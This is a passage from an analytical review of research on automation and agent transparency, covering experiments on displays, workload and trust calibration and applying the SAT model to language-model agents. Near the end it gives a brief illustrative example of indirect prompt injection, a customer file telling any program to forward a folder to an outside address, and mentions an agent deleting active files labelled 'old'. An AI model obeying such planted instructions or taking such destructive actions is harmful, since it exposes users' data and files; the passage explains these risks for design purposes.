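In five of the review's studies, people supervised an agent, watching it carry out a task and intervening when necessary. Two of these studies concerned unmanned aircraft. The displays showed an aircraft's past, present or projected flight path, or let the operator exchange messages with it. In one message, the aircraft requested that the operator control its altitude and speed because it could follow its flight path by itself. People with this information had better awareness and reported lower workload. There was also some evidence that they steered aircraft away from hazards sooner and found more of the items they were looking for.

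A supervisor who knows what an aircraft can and can't do can tell which parts of the job remain hers. Without that information, she may waste effort watching something the aircraft handles well and neglect something it can't handle.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic experiments in the review, three studies with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant.

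In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components of the plant. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, gave details of the controllers and their programs, and announced what the automation was doing. With this version, operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations, completed more of their goals and rated the work as less complex.

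In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher on SART when spoken messages explained what equipment had failed and why. Messages about the automation's behaviour alone did not have this effect. The explanations that raised the ratings are Level 2 information in the SAT model. Because SART relies on self-ratings, the operators may only have felt better informed.

In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant through a cold start-up, and the operators had to step in if something interrupted it. The transparent version had separate displays listing the agent's planned, current and past actions, its place in the sequence, and any alerts. In the other version, operators worked out what the agent was doing from the state of the plant. The displays did not improve awareness, lower workload or help operators complete the start-up. Operators with the displays also detected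 fewer deviations and verified less of the system's information.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the new displays drew their attention away from the plant. This seems plausible, because a note beside a pump appears where the operator is already looking, but a list of an agent's actions on another screen requires her to look away. Even if the list is accurate, she may miss a pressure reading drifting out of range while she reads it.

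The third experiment differed from the others both in how much the automation did and in where operators found information about it, so the experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences. People may find it hard to supervise an agent that controls a whole plant, however good its displays are, or the same information might have helped if the designers had built it into the usual screens. The transparent displays in the component experiments also included some dedicated screens, so a separate screen is not necessarily harmful.

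Another study of supervision found little benefit. Participants watched a simple robot follow a track and put it back whenever it strayed. The robot either reported only what it detected and did, such as turning left because of an obstacle, or also explained that it was doing so to avoid a collision. The explanation did not improve awareness, which is unsurprising because most people would guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle. Greater transparency also raised workload without improving performance.

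### Watching without intervening

The Autonomous Squad Member experiments tested people who had no control over the robot. In the main experiment, each participant used four versions of the display, in varying order, while watching for threats in a simulated environment. The simulation paused when the robot met an obstacle, and participants answered SAGAT-style questions about its status, its reasons and what would happen next.

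Adding the predicted outcome to a display of the robot's status and reasoning helped participants answer questions about the robot's reasoning and future state. It made no difference to their answers about the robot's current status, which every version of the display showed. The effects were modest. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the display accounted for roughly 6% or 7% of the variation in scores. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve the answers further.

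Surprisingly, a forecast helped people understand the robot's reasons, perhaps because they worked backwards from the predicted outcome. If the robot predicts that it will lose time but save fuel, a participant can infer that it was trying to save fuel, even if the single icon for its motive meant little to her. The fuller display may also simply have contained more of the answers, since people can better answer questions about what the robot expects when they can see its prediction on the screen.

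Two other squad-robot experiments in the review found no improvement in awareness. One of them displayed the factors underlying the information on the simpler panel. A study of people watching a self-driving car also found no improvement. There is also little evidence that transparency helped squad-robot participants spot threats around them, the only task they had to perform themselves.

The experiments' design partly explains these weak results. A transparent display can improve performance only if the operator can act on the information. Someone who must accept or reject a plan can use the agent's reasons immediately, and the experimenter can count the correct decisions. A supervisor can use them to decide when to take over. Someone watching a robot she can't redirect has no such decision to make, so the experimenter can measure little except what she remembers when the simulation stops.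 In a real squad, a soldier who understood the robot might respond by moving or calling for help, and these experiments would miss that benefit.

### What the extra information costs

Chen and colleagues expected fuller displays to raise workload, but only two studies in the review found an increase, using different measures. In the main squad-robot experiment, eye tracking showed longer fixations as transparency increased. In the experiment with the robot on a track, scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire rose, mainly because of the odd increase in physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to extra reading.

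Neither result shows that participants were overloaded. The squad-robot participants' answers on the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, did not differ between displays. They may have looked longer at the fuller display because it contained more to read, without finding the task any harder. Mercado and colleagues used both the questionnaire and several eye-tracking measures and found no change in either.

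Workload also stayed the same for the nuclear operators supervising the plant-wide agent, and none of the studies of people judging proposals found a change. Workload fell for the operators working with automated components, for the supervisors of unmanned aircraft, and for people flying with an automated wingman that announced its intention to support them and correct their errors. The wingman's message may have reduced workload by reassuring them that help was available.

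Extra information can reduce effort when it spares the operator a calculation. Suppose she has to send either an aircraft that is 30 kilometres away and flies at 180 kilometres an hour, or a boat that is 6 kilometres away and travels at 30. To compare their arrival times from these figures alone, she has to divide each distance by the speed, convert the results to minutes, and remember one while working out the other. If the display also shows that the aircraft will arrive in 10 minutes and the boat in 12, she only has to compare two numbers.

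Whether workload rises or falls depends on which of these effects is larger. An operator comparing plans would otherwise do much of the arithmetic herself, so the display can save her at least as much time as she spends reading it. Someone who only monitors a robot may have no arithmetic to avoid. The benefit also disappears if an operator doesn't trust the agent's figures and recalculates them.

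Workload scores can miss the extra time people take. Participants without a time limit may cope with a fuller display by slowing down, as those of Stowers and colleagues did, and then report that the task was no more demanding. Two of the other studies of proposals found that people responded faster with greater transparency. Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but they took longer and their workload rose. That experiment is not one of the two in the review that found increased workload. A few extra seconds could matter much more when identifying an approaching aircraft than when planning a patrol. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested whether time pressure or additional work would undermine the benefits of transparency.

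### A test with Army pilots

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a more demanding test with a much less favourable result. Twenty-four qualified Army aviators worked on four computer tasks at once while a program estimated their workload and offered automation to relieve them. The transparent display showed the automation's state and rationale, which the opaque display omitted. In half the sessions the pilot decided whether to hand over a task, and in the other half the program took it. Each pilot completed all four combinations of display and handover method.

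Transparency raised workload substantially, although the researchers had predicted that it would reduce it. The statistic η², which indicates how much of the variation in scores is associated with the display, was 0.35 for workload. With the transparent display, pilots also handled the combined tasks less efficiently and monitored the system less well. They understood and anticipated the situation better with the opaque display (η² = 0.29). Being able to choose when to hand over a task helped their comprehension even more (η² = 0.58).

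The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handovers, and the worst was a transparent display with forced handovers. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays as the default for Army aviation, with transparency available during particular flight phases or on request.

Some of the increase in workload may reflect how it was measured. The combined measure included eye tracking as well as ratings, performance and heart activity, and people move their eyes differently when a screen contains an extra panel. But that doesn't explain the worse performance or lower awareness.

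More likely, the pilots had little use for the information. The students in the IMPACT experiments had to find errors in a plan, and the agent's reasoning was the best evidence they had. The pilots had to keep four tasks going, and an explanation of why the automation should take over one of them did not help with the other three. Reading it also took their attention away from the work, as the extra screen did for the nuclear operators.

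Another strength of the study is that its participants were experienced, although they worked on a computer test battery instead of flying. A pilot in a familiar cockpit might find it easier to take in another display. Even so, the study is strong evidence against adding transparency to every busy workstation on the assumption that it has no drawbacks.

### How far the results generalise

Twelve of the 17 studies in the review used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents who took part for course credit or payment. Four used people the reviewers count as experts, but in two of these they were ordinary drivers. The other two used nuclear operators and airline pilots, the only participants with professional training in the kind of work they were simulating. The remaining study did not specify its participants.

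It's unclear which way this biases the results. Students may gain more from explanations because they have no experience to rely on, while professionals may already know most of what an agent would tell them. But professionals can spot a bad reason that a student would accept. The nuclear experiments suggest that professionals can benefit when the information fits their existing displays.

A later experiment had similar results. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload.

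Samples in the review ranged from 10 to 176 people. Small samples are a particular problem for the claim that transparency adds no workload, because a study of a few dozen people can easily miss a modest increase. Several studies that found no significant difference make a large general increase unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

The studies also used different instruments. Some measured awareness with SAGAT and others with SART or a rating of confidence. They measured workload with eye movements, a second task and at least five kinds of questionnaire. These instruments measure different things, so a study that found lower perceived complexity may not contradict one that found longer fixations.

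### Two meta-analyses

In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis of 81 studies on transparency, combining the sizes of the effects found. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-supervised, reports its main results. Introducing or increasing transparency reduced errors by 0.99 on a scale where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. If these are standard deviations and scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the more transparent system made fewer errors than about 84% of people with the less transparent one.

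With transparency, the reduction in errors was 1.02 for routine work but only 0.44 when the automation failed and people had to recover. The smaller benefit matters because failures are the main reason for having an operator. Trust rose by 0.81 and dependence on the automation by 0.45. Dependence increased more for failures (0.92) than for routine work (0.22). This is hard to reconcile with fewer errors, since people who depend on failing automation should make more of them, but the separate averages may come from different experiments.

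Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. One analysis included only comparisons between displays that differed by a single type of information. Comparing status alone with status and reasoning would qualify, for example, but comparing Level 1 with all three levels would not. From the ten studies that remained, she writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, "we cannot conclude that, on average, transparency intervention improves task performance".

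The two results conflict less than they seem to. Failing to find a reliable average effect in ten studies doesn't show that the average is zero. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one study to the next. With so few studies and such widely scattered effects, the estimate of the average is very uncertain, and the analysis might miss even a useful benefit.

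They also measured different changes. Sargent and colleagues combined experiments that introduced transparency or increased its level, which in many cases meant adding several kinds of information at once. Rajabiyazdi isolated one addition at a time. If operators need both the agent's reasons and its uncertainty, adding the two together could help considerably even if adding either alone does little. The IMPACT results somewhat support this, since students rejected bad plans most often when they had both. The outcomes may differ too, because Sargent and colleagues' figure concerns errors, whereas Rajabiyazdi combined a broader set of task performance measures.

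Rajabiyazdi's approach is better suited to identifying which information produces a benefit, but it leaves few studies to analyse. The larger meta-analysis gives a better idea of how transparent systems have performed overall, if the experiments are similar enough to average. Rajabiyazdi doubts that they are, and notes that Sargent and colleagues did not specify their basis for comparison.

Her own experiment illustrates the problem. She asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with help from a machine-learning model. They saw the decision rules the model had used, a graph of how much each feature of the data had influenced its conclusion, or both. She found no evidence that presenting the rationale improved performance, trust, reliance or workload. Such a graph and a list of a vehicle's capabilities both count as an agent's reasoning, but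 people can check a vehicle's capabilities against their orders much more easily than they can check the weight a model gave to a sensor reading.

The agent's reliability may also matter. In Short's own two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school based on a snow forecast that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Some of them also saw the raw data. There were signs that the data helped more when the forecasts were less reliable, as one would expect, since there were more errors to find.

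Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or study quality when she presented her results. Experiments in which transparency helped are easier to publish than those in which it had no effect, so the average effect in published studies may be higher than the true effect.

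## Does transparency calibrate trust, or only increase agreement?

Transparent displays lead people to accept more of an agent's correct advice, but don't reliably lead them to reject more of its wrong advice. Overall accuracy scores don't show this difference, because when most advice is correct, an operator can raise her score just by agreeing more often, even though she will also accept more of the agent's wrong advice.

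Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments that count responses to right and wrong advice separately. They based the displays on the SAT model and consulted Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group on their design. The experiments use nearly the same task, so their results are easier to compare than those of unrelated studies.

### Choosing between two vehicles

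On each mission, the participant sends one of two unmanned vehicles to a search area. Each vehicle is scored on travel time, how easily others will spot it and fuel use, and lower scores are better. Weightings show how much each score matters on that mission. If they are 80%, 10% and 10%, the participant only has to compare the vehicles on one score. If they are 40%, 40% and 20%, the participant has to consider at least two.

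Hazards such as rain change the scores. The map shows four hazards and marks which score each one affects and by how much, but only those on a vehicle's path count. A program called the Recommender uses all this to propose one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant chooses a plan, usually within 25 or 30 seconds, and then learns whether her choice and the Recommender's recommendation were right.

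The plainer display shows how the Recommender weighted the scores, which is roughly Level 1 information. The fuller display adds Levels 2 and 3. It labels the better and poorer vehicle on each score and draws a bar for each vehicle. It lists above each bar the hazards the Recommender took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each. A green outline marks the vehicle the Recommender calculated to be better.

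When the Recommender gives wrong advice, it has missed a hazard, miscalculated its effect, or both. The fuller display shows the mistake. If a hazard adds 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey but the Recommender adds only 10, the participant can see 14 on the map and 10 on the graph. If the Recommender missed the hazard, its symbol appears on the map but not above the bar on the graph. The participant can't simply reject every plan that contains a mistake, because some of the Recommender's errors are too small to change which vehicle is better.

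The display therefore accurately shows a faulty calculation. A participant who compared the display with the map carefully enough would catch every error.

### More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice rejected

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with each of two displays, one fuller than the other. With the fuller display, they accepted 91% of the right advice, compared with 86%, and rejected 73% of the wrong advice, compared with 72%. Only the first of these differences was statistically significant. The students also made correct decisions about a second faster with the fuller display, reported slightly less workload, and rated the Recommender higher for trust and usability.

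*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments on the task and found the same pattern. The fuller display raised the hit rate and sensitivity, made correct decisions faster, lowered workload and increased trust. It did not improve the correct rejection rate, and it increased the bias towards agreeing.

The pooled analysis deserves credit for including two new experiments that found no significant overall gain in sensitivity. Both also let participants choose their own display. But all six experiments come from the same research group, and the pool may leave out some less favourable work. Sensitivity rose in all four of the earlier experiments it includes, and two 2021 experiments with worse results seem to be missing. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021)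 found no gain in accuracy on a similar task. In the other experiment, led by Bhaskara, greater transparency reduced both sensitivity and the rate at which people rejected wrong advice.

### What the measures mean

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. With a plain display, an operator accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so she makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions. With a transparent display, she accepts 90% of the right ones and still accepts 50% of the wrong ones, for 72 + 10 = 82 correct decisions. Her score improves, but she catches 10 of the agent's 20 mistakes with either display.

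Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c, which measures response bias, from two proportions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing.

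In the example, d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.28. The table compares this with three other ways her decisions could have changed.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Mistakes caught, out of 20 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 50% | 74 | 10 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Transparent, more right advice accepted | 90% | 50% | 82 | 10 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
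| Transparent, more of both accepted | 90% | 60% | 80 | 8 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Merely persuasive | 90% | 67% | 79 | 7 | 0.84 | −0.86 |
| Transparent, more wrong advice rejected | 80% | 33% | 77 | 13 | 1.28 | −0.20 |

The merely persuasive display doesn't help the operator tell right advice from wrong, but her accuracy score still rises from 74 to 79 because most of the advice she now accepts is right. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. Sensitivity (d′) is a better guide, but it can also mislead. If she accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong, her d′ is higher than with the plain display, but she catches less of the wrong advice.

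The Western Australian results look most like the second row. If the displays had merely persuaded people, acceptance of wrong advice would have risen too, but in the pooled analysis it did not reliably change. The finding of "more bias" is largely another description of the higher hit rate, because c depends on both rates and must fall whenever people accept more right advice and the same amount of wrong advice.

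On this task, transparency helps people recognise good advice and improves their net accuracy, as well as increasing agreement. In the 2024 experiment, the students' hit and correct rejection rates work out at about 82.5 correct decisions per 100 missions with the plainer display and 86.5 with the fuller one. They would have scored 75 by accepting all the advice.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the third row of the table, the operator accepts eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones than in the first. This is an improvement unless accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It may not do that much harm in planning a delivery, but it surely does when the recommendation could send a convoy over a mine.

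Leaning towards agreement can be the best policy. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, signal detection theory says the most correct decisions come from setting c to the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right advice, divided by d′. For an agent that is right 80% of the time and an operator with a d′ of 1.28, that value is about −1.08. She would then accept 96% of the right advice and 67% of the wrong advice. In 100 decisions, she would make 83 correctly and catch about seven of the agent's 20 mistakes. To make the most correct decisions, she should therefore let more mistakes through than she does in the second row. Employers who keep a person in the loop mainly to catch the agent's mistakes are giving her a different goal.

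### A good record and a confident label

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency would stop people from rejecting good advice because the adviser has a poor record, or accepting bad advice because the adviser has a good one. The less transparent display already included Levels 1 and 2, with the Recommender's final scores. The more transparent display added Level 3, which showed the hazards behind each score and their projected effects. The Recommender was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest.

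Without the Level 3 information, participants had a lower hit rate when the Recommender was less reliable, but with it, reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that low reliability causes. However, they did not count a hit if a participant missed an inconsequential error, even if she accepted the right plan, so some of the improvement may come from better detection of small errors.

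The fuller display did not help participants catch the 90% reliable Recommender's errors. They rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the fuller display and 67% with the less transparent one. With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of the 65% reliable Recommender's wrong plans, but the evidence that higher reliability made participants less likely to reject wrong plans is only moderate. The researchers had planned this comparison, but their broader analysis found no significant effect of reliability or interaction with transparency. Each participant in the high-reliability groups also saw at most 12 wrong plans in 120 missions, so one decision could change a participant's score considerably.

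A label showing when the advice is doubtful might work better, because the operator could save her effort for those cases. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned during training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched the Recommender's actual accuracy.

The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they did not make the fuller display more useful. But the students did pay attention to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of its right advice, 87% instead of 91%. They were therefore more sceptical of the less confident advice, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) did not differ significantly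 between the two labels.

The labels could still have helped, because people should lean further towards agreeing with advice that is more likely to be right. For students with this level of sensitivity, the formula above gives an ideal c of roughly −0.2 for the less confident advice and −1.2 for the highly confident advice. The students' actual averages were −0.23 and −0.53. They leaned towards agreeing with the less confident advice about as much as they should have, but leaned too little towards agreeing with the highly confident advice to benefit fully from the label. This calculation is approximate because it uses group averages and each student saw few wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident".

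Confidence information may work better when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for handling aircraft icing. The aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, and pilots who could see its confidence accepted wrong advice less often. Some always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which usually worked. That rule would usually fail if low-confidence advice were right 60% of the time. A confidence label can also mislead an operator if the agent reports high confidence because it hasn't detected that information is missing.

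### Why wrong advice still gets through

Gegoff and colleagues' main explanation is that people check a reliable adviser less. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody tracked where participants looked. They may instead have examined the graph and misunderstood it.

Loft and colleagues measured how often participants checked the advice. Participants could verify it with a calculator, but lost money each time they did. When a decision carried a larger financial risk, they checked more often and rejected more wrong advice, so people can catch more errors when they have a reason to try. A later experiment in the programme used similar incentives but did not reproduce this effect.

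Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less and were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display already contained what participants would have calculated, because they then reached equally good decisions with less effort. But the result is also consistent with automation bias, which psychologists define as using an aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A detailed graph may encourage this bias because it looks like evidence that somebody has already done the checking.

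The design of the fuller display may also contribute. Its labels and green outlines summarise the comparison between the vehicles, so participants can quickly see why Plan A looks better. When the Recommender is right, they can accept the plan with less effort, which would explain the faster decisions and lower workload. When it is wrong, the labels and outlines may be wrong too, and participants have to ignore them and check the numbers against the map, or notice that a symbol is missing. People generally find it harder to notice that something is missing than that it is present. The results don't give separate detection rates for omissions and miscalculations, so this explanation is untested.

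The kind of mistake probably matters too. In the first IMPACT experiment, fuller displays helped students reject bad plans, but the students only had to notice that the agent's reasons conflicted with messages they had read, not check a calculation.

### One reason or more

The experiments with the route-planning agent RoboLeader involved the same kind of mistake. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes them in full. In the first, 60 people supervised a convoy while watching for threats and answering questions from their commander. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. The commander's messages contained everything needed to identify the wrong suggestions, such as a report that a hazard on the original route had cleared.

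Each participant saw one of the three kinds of message in the table.

| Content of RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Share of wrong suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 46% |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 81% |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 56% |

Adding a reason made participants much better at rejecting wrong suggestions, with no significant difference between groups in how often they rejected right ones. This is better than the Western Australian result, since participants caught more mistakes without becoming more sceptical in general. For example, a participant who read that the agent wanted to avoid a possible roadside bomb could compare this with the commander's latest message. The effect was large, although each group had only 20 people.

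An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), describes the worse decisions with the fullest messages as a return of automation bias. The researchers counted a participant as complacent whenever she accepted a wrong suggestion, which doesn't distinguish participants who didn't bother to check from those who checked and were confused.

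Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, conclude from eye movements that participants who were given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the fullest messages were more likely to have been overwhelmed by the amount or type of information. The fullest messages added only a single number, so the difficulty was probably in deciding what it meant. Designers would need to give complacent operators some incentive to look, and confused operators less information or a clearer explanation.

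### When the display cannot reveal the mistake

Short's thesis deals with a different obstacle, that the information shown may contain no sign of the error. In her school-closure task, participants were supposed to close the school if at least six inches of snow fell. The data behind the forecasts consisted of icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm's direction.

In the first experiment, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as might happen if the weather changed. In the second experiment, the data agreed with the snow that actually fell. A wrong forecast therefore conflicted with the data, as if the program had miscalculated, and an attentive participant could in principle notice the conflict.

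In the first experiment, seeing the data made participants' decisions less accurate. It did not change how often they followed the forecast, so they must have rejected it at the wrong times. In the second, the data could expose the forecast's errors, so it was sensible that participants who saw the data followed the forecast less often. But their decisions were not significantly more accurate. They had become more sceptical without reliably identifying which forecasts were wrong, much like the students in Western Australia when the Recommender was only somewhat confident.

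Short thinks her participants did not interpret the icons as she had intended, and several said they were confused. They knew which icons suggested heavier snow, but nobody told them how many inches a given combination implied, so they could not tell whether a forecast of four inches conflicted with a storm with three warning signs. In the Western Australian task, by contrast, a 14 on the map clearly conflicts with a 10 on the graph.

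The thesis does not settle the question, because each block had only ten forecasts. A 90% reliable block therefore had only one wrong forecast, which is too few to measure how well an individual rejects wrong advice. Each block also had its own fixed list of forecasts, and participants were much less accurate when the prediction was close to six inches, so some of the difference between displays may come from the forecasts themselves.

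Participants given the 90% reliable forecasts did worse than they would have by following every one, whether or not they also saw the data. Short relates this to earlier experiments in which people who used a highly reliable aid were less accurate than the aid alone. Such users reject good advice when they think they know better. The operator in the worked example does the same with the plain display, making 74 correct decisions when she would have made 80 by always agreeing.

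### Rated trust and calibrated trust

Most of these experiments also measured trust by questionnaire. Participants in Western Australia rated statements such as "I trust the Recommender" on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher rating doesn't show that trust is better calibrated, and in several experiments higher ratings accompanied worse decisions.

In the 2024 experiment, average trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 with the fuller display, although the Recommender was 75% reliable with both displays. The increase would be an improvement if the students had trusted the Recommender too little before, but there is no way to tell, because nobody has established which score on a five-point scale corresponds to 75% reliability.

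The rise in trust is also surprising, because Chen and colleagues expected trust to fall when a display reveals an agent's faults, and the fuller display revealed every miscalculation the Recommender made. The students may not have noticed most of the miscalculations, or they may have rated the Recommender more highly because they could see how it worked. In the second case, the score partly measures how much they liked the display.

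Gegoff and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Ratings depended strongly on the Recommender's reliability, averaging 2.30 when it was 65% reliable and 3.14 when it was 90% reliable, but did not depend on transparency. The fuller display improved participants' individual decisions without changing their general opinion of the Recommender, as one would expect if it helps people judge particular recommendations.

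Among RoboLeader's supervisors, the group that saw a reason for the agent's suggestions made the best decisions but gave the lowest trust ratings. The two groups that accepted more wrong suggestions gave higher ratings, so a designer who relied on the trust questionnaire would have chosen one of the worse displays.

Short asked about trust before each decision, after each outcome and at the end of each block. In her first experiment, the data increased trust from moment to moment but not in the final rating, and made decisions less accurate. In the second, the data increased trust at all three points, yet participants followed the forecasts less. They may have trusted the data and answered as if the question were about the forecaster.

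Calibrated trust therefore has to be measured from people's decisions, using both the share of right advice they accept and the share of wrong advice they reject. This applies to a language-model agent's code repair as well as to a convoy's route. Asking people which display they prefer is no substitute. In Short's two experiments, 78% and 84% of participants preferred the forecasts that came with data. More than half in each experiment thought those forecasts were more accurate, although both kinds of forecast were wrong equally often.

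## How do the three levels apply to a language-model agent?

The SAT model's levels work fairly well as a checklist of what the user of a language-model agent needs to know. They are harder to turn into a display, because the designer doesn't know what people will ask the agent to do, and the user is often doing something else while the agent works.

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to archive the old customer files. The agent can read and move files on the firm's shared drive but can't access the billing records. The owner hasn't said what she means by "old". The table gives messages the agent might show her before it moves anything.

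| Level | Useful message | Unhelpful message | Decision the user can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will move customer files that nobody has edited for two years to the Archive folder. 1,140 of 3,200 files match. None moved yet. | Archiving old customer files. Step 2 of 5. | Whether this is the job she meant |
| 2 | Assumes that an unedited file belongs to a former customer. Could not check this against billing records (no access). Rejected sorting by creation date, because long-standing customers have the oldest files. | Selected the most suitable criterion after careful analysis. | Whether to accept the rule, supply a better one or grant access to the billing records |
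| 3 | You can undo the move for 30 days. Links to these files from other programs will stop working. The batch may include some current customers; the number is unknown without billing records. | The task should complete successfully. Confidence: 92%. | Whether to go ahead, try a small batch first or wait |

The unhelpful messages may all be accurate. "Step 2 of 5" is Level 1 information, but it could not give her a reason to stop the agent. The useful messages contain claims she can check against what she knows. If many of her customers have contracts that renew every year without anyone opening the file, she will see at once that the Level 2 assumption is wrong. Participants in the IMPACT and RoboLeader experiments caught bad advice in much the same way, by comparing the agent's reasons with messages they had read.

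### Level 1: goal, plan, actions and changes

An agent that only repeats its owner's words does not show her how it interpreted them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI agents fail, gives the illustrative example of an agent that deletes active files matching the word "old". To act on "old", the agent has to turn it into a rule that software can apply, and the owner needs to see that rule. Restating the goal as "delete files with 'old' in the name" would have exposed two misreadings before the agent deleted anything.

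Level 1 also covers the plan, the current step and the tool calls. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the values the agent passes to the tool, such as a folder and a cut-off date. If the agent passes a cut-off of two months instead of two years, it will follow the approved plan but archive most of the firm's current customers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in an argument, but one who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The squad robot's designers hardly faced this problem, because the robot had only a few actions to report.

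Permissions matter more than they did in the laboratory. The IMPACT planner could only recommend a plan, so its operator did not have to wonder what else it might do. An agent with a terminal may be able to delete files, install programs or send email, even if its plan includes none of these. The owner should know what the agent can do as well as what it intends to do. A permission can also be a Level 2 constraint. Here, the agent relied on editing dates because it had no access to billing records.

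The last part of Level 1 is the list of changes made. For the archive job, this would include the files moved and anything else the agent created or changed, such as a new folder or a sharing setting. Even within Level 1, some information comes from the software's log, and some, such as the restated goal and the plan, comes from the agent's own account, which may not match what it does.

### Level 2: reasons, assumptions and sources

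Assumptions are probably the most useful part of Level 2, because they are where the user is most likely to have information the agent lacks. Constraints and rejected options also help. When the owner reads that the agent considered and rejected the creation date, she learns that there was a choice and may think of a better option, such as the date of the last order.

The agent should also show which sources it relied on, such as file dates, a retention policy it found on the drive or a note saved from an earlier session. This also matters for security because, as Syed and colleagues explain, language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text that they read while working. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Suppose one customer file contains a sentence telling any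 program that reads it to forward the folder to an outside address. If the agent obeys and reports that it "forwarded the folder as instructed", the report is accurate but misleading. To understand what happened, the owner would also need to see that the instruction came from the file.

An agent built on the beliefs-desires-intentions framework keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in separate stores, which a designer can display. A language model has no such store of beliefs. Its behavior depends on the text in its context and on patterns learned in training, so any reasons it gives have to be generated when they are needed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report by autonomous-agent researchers, suggests pairing the language model with an explicit record of beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments. The model would propose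 interpretations, and the record would hold the evidence for each one and its degree of certainty. This would bring a language-model agent closer to the kind of agent the SAT model was designed for, but the language model could still put a wrong interpretation in the record.

### Level 3: outcomes and what the uncertainty is about

"Confidence: 92%" could mean the chance that the move command runs without an error, that the editing date correctly identifies former customers, or that "old" meant former customers. The owner would respond differently to each. She can ignore the risk of a failed command if the agent will try again, but she might check the billing records to see whether the editing date works, and only she can say what she meant by "old".

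An agent that reports a percentage also needs to say whether it applies to each file or to the whole job. If the agent is 99% likely to be right about each file, about 11 of the 1,140 files it moves will belong in the current folder. If it is 99% likely to get the whole job right, there will probably be no errors at all. Errors can also accumulate over steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100). Agents do notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real chance of success may be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the reliability of a single step alone.

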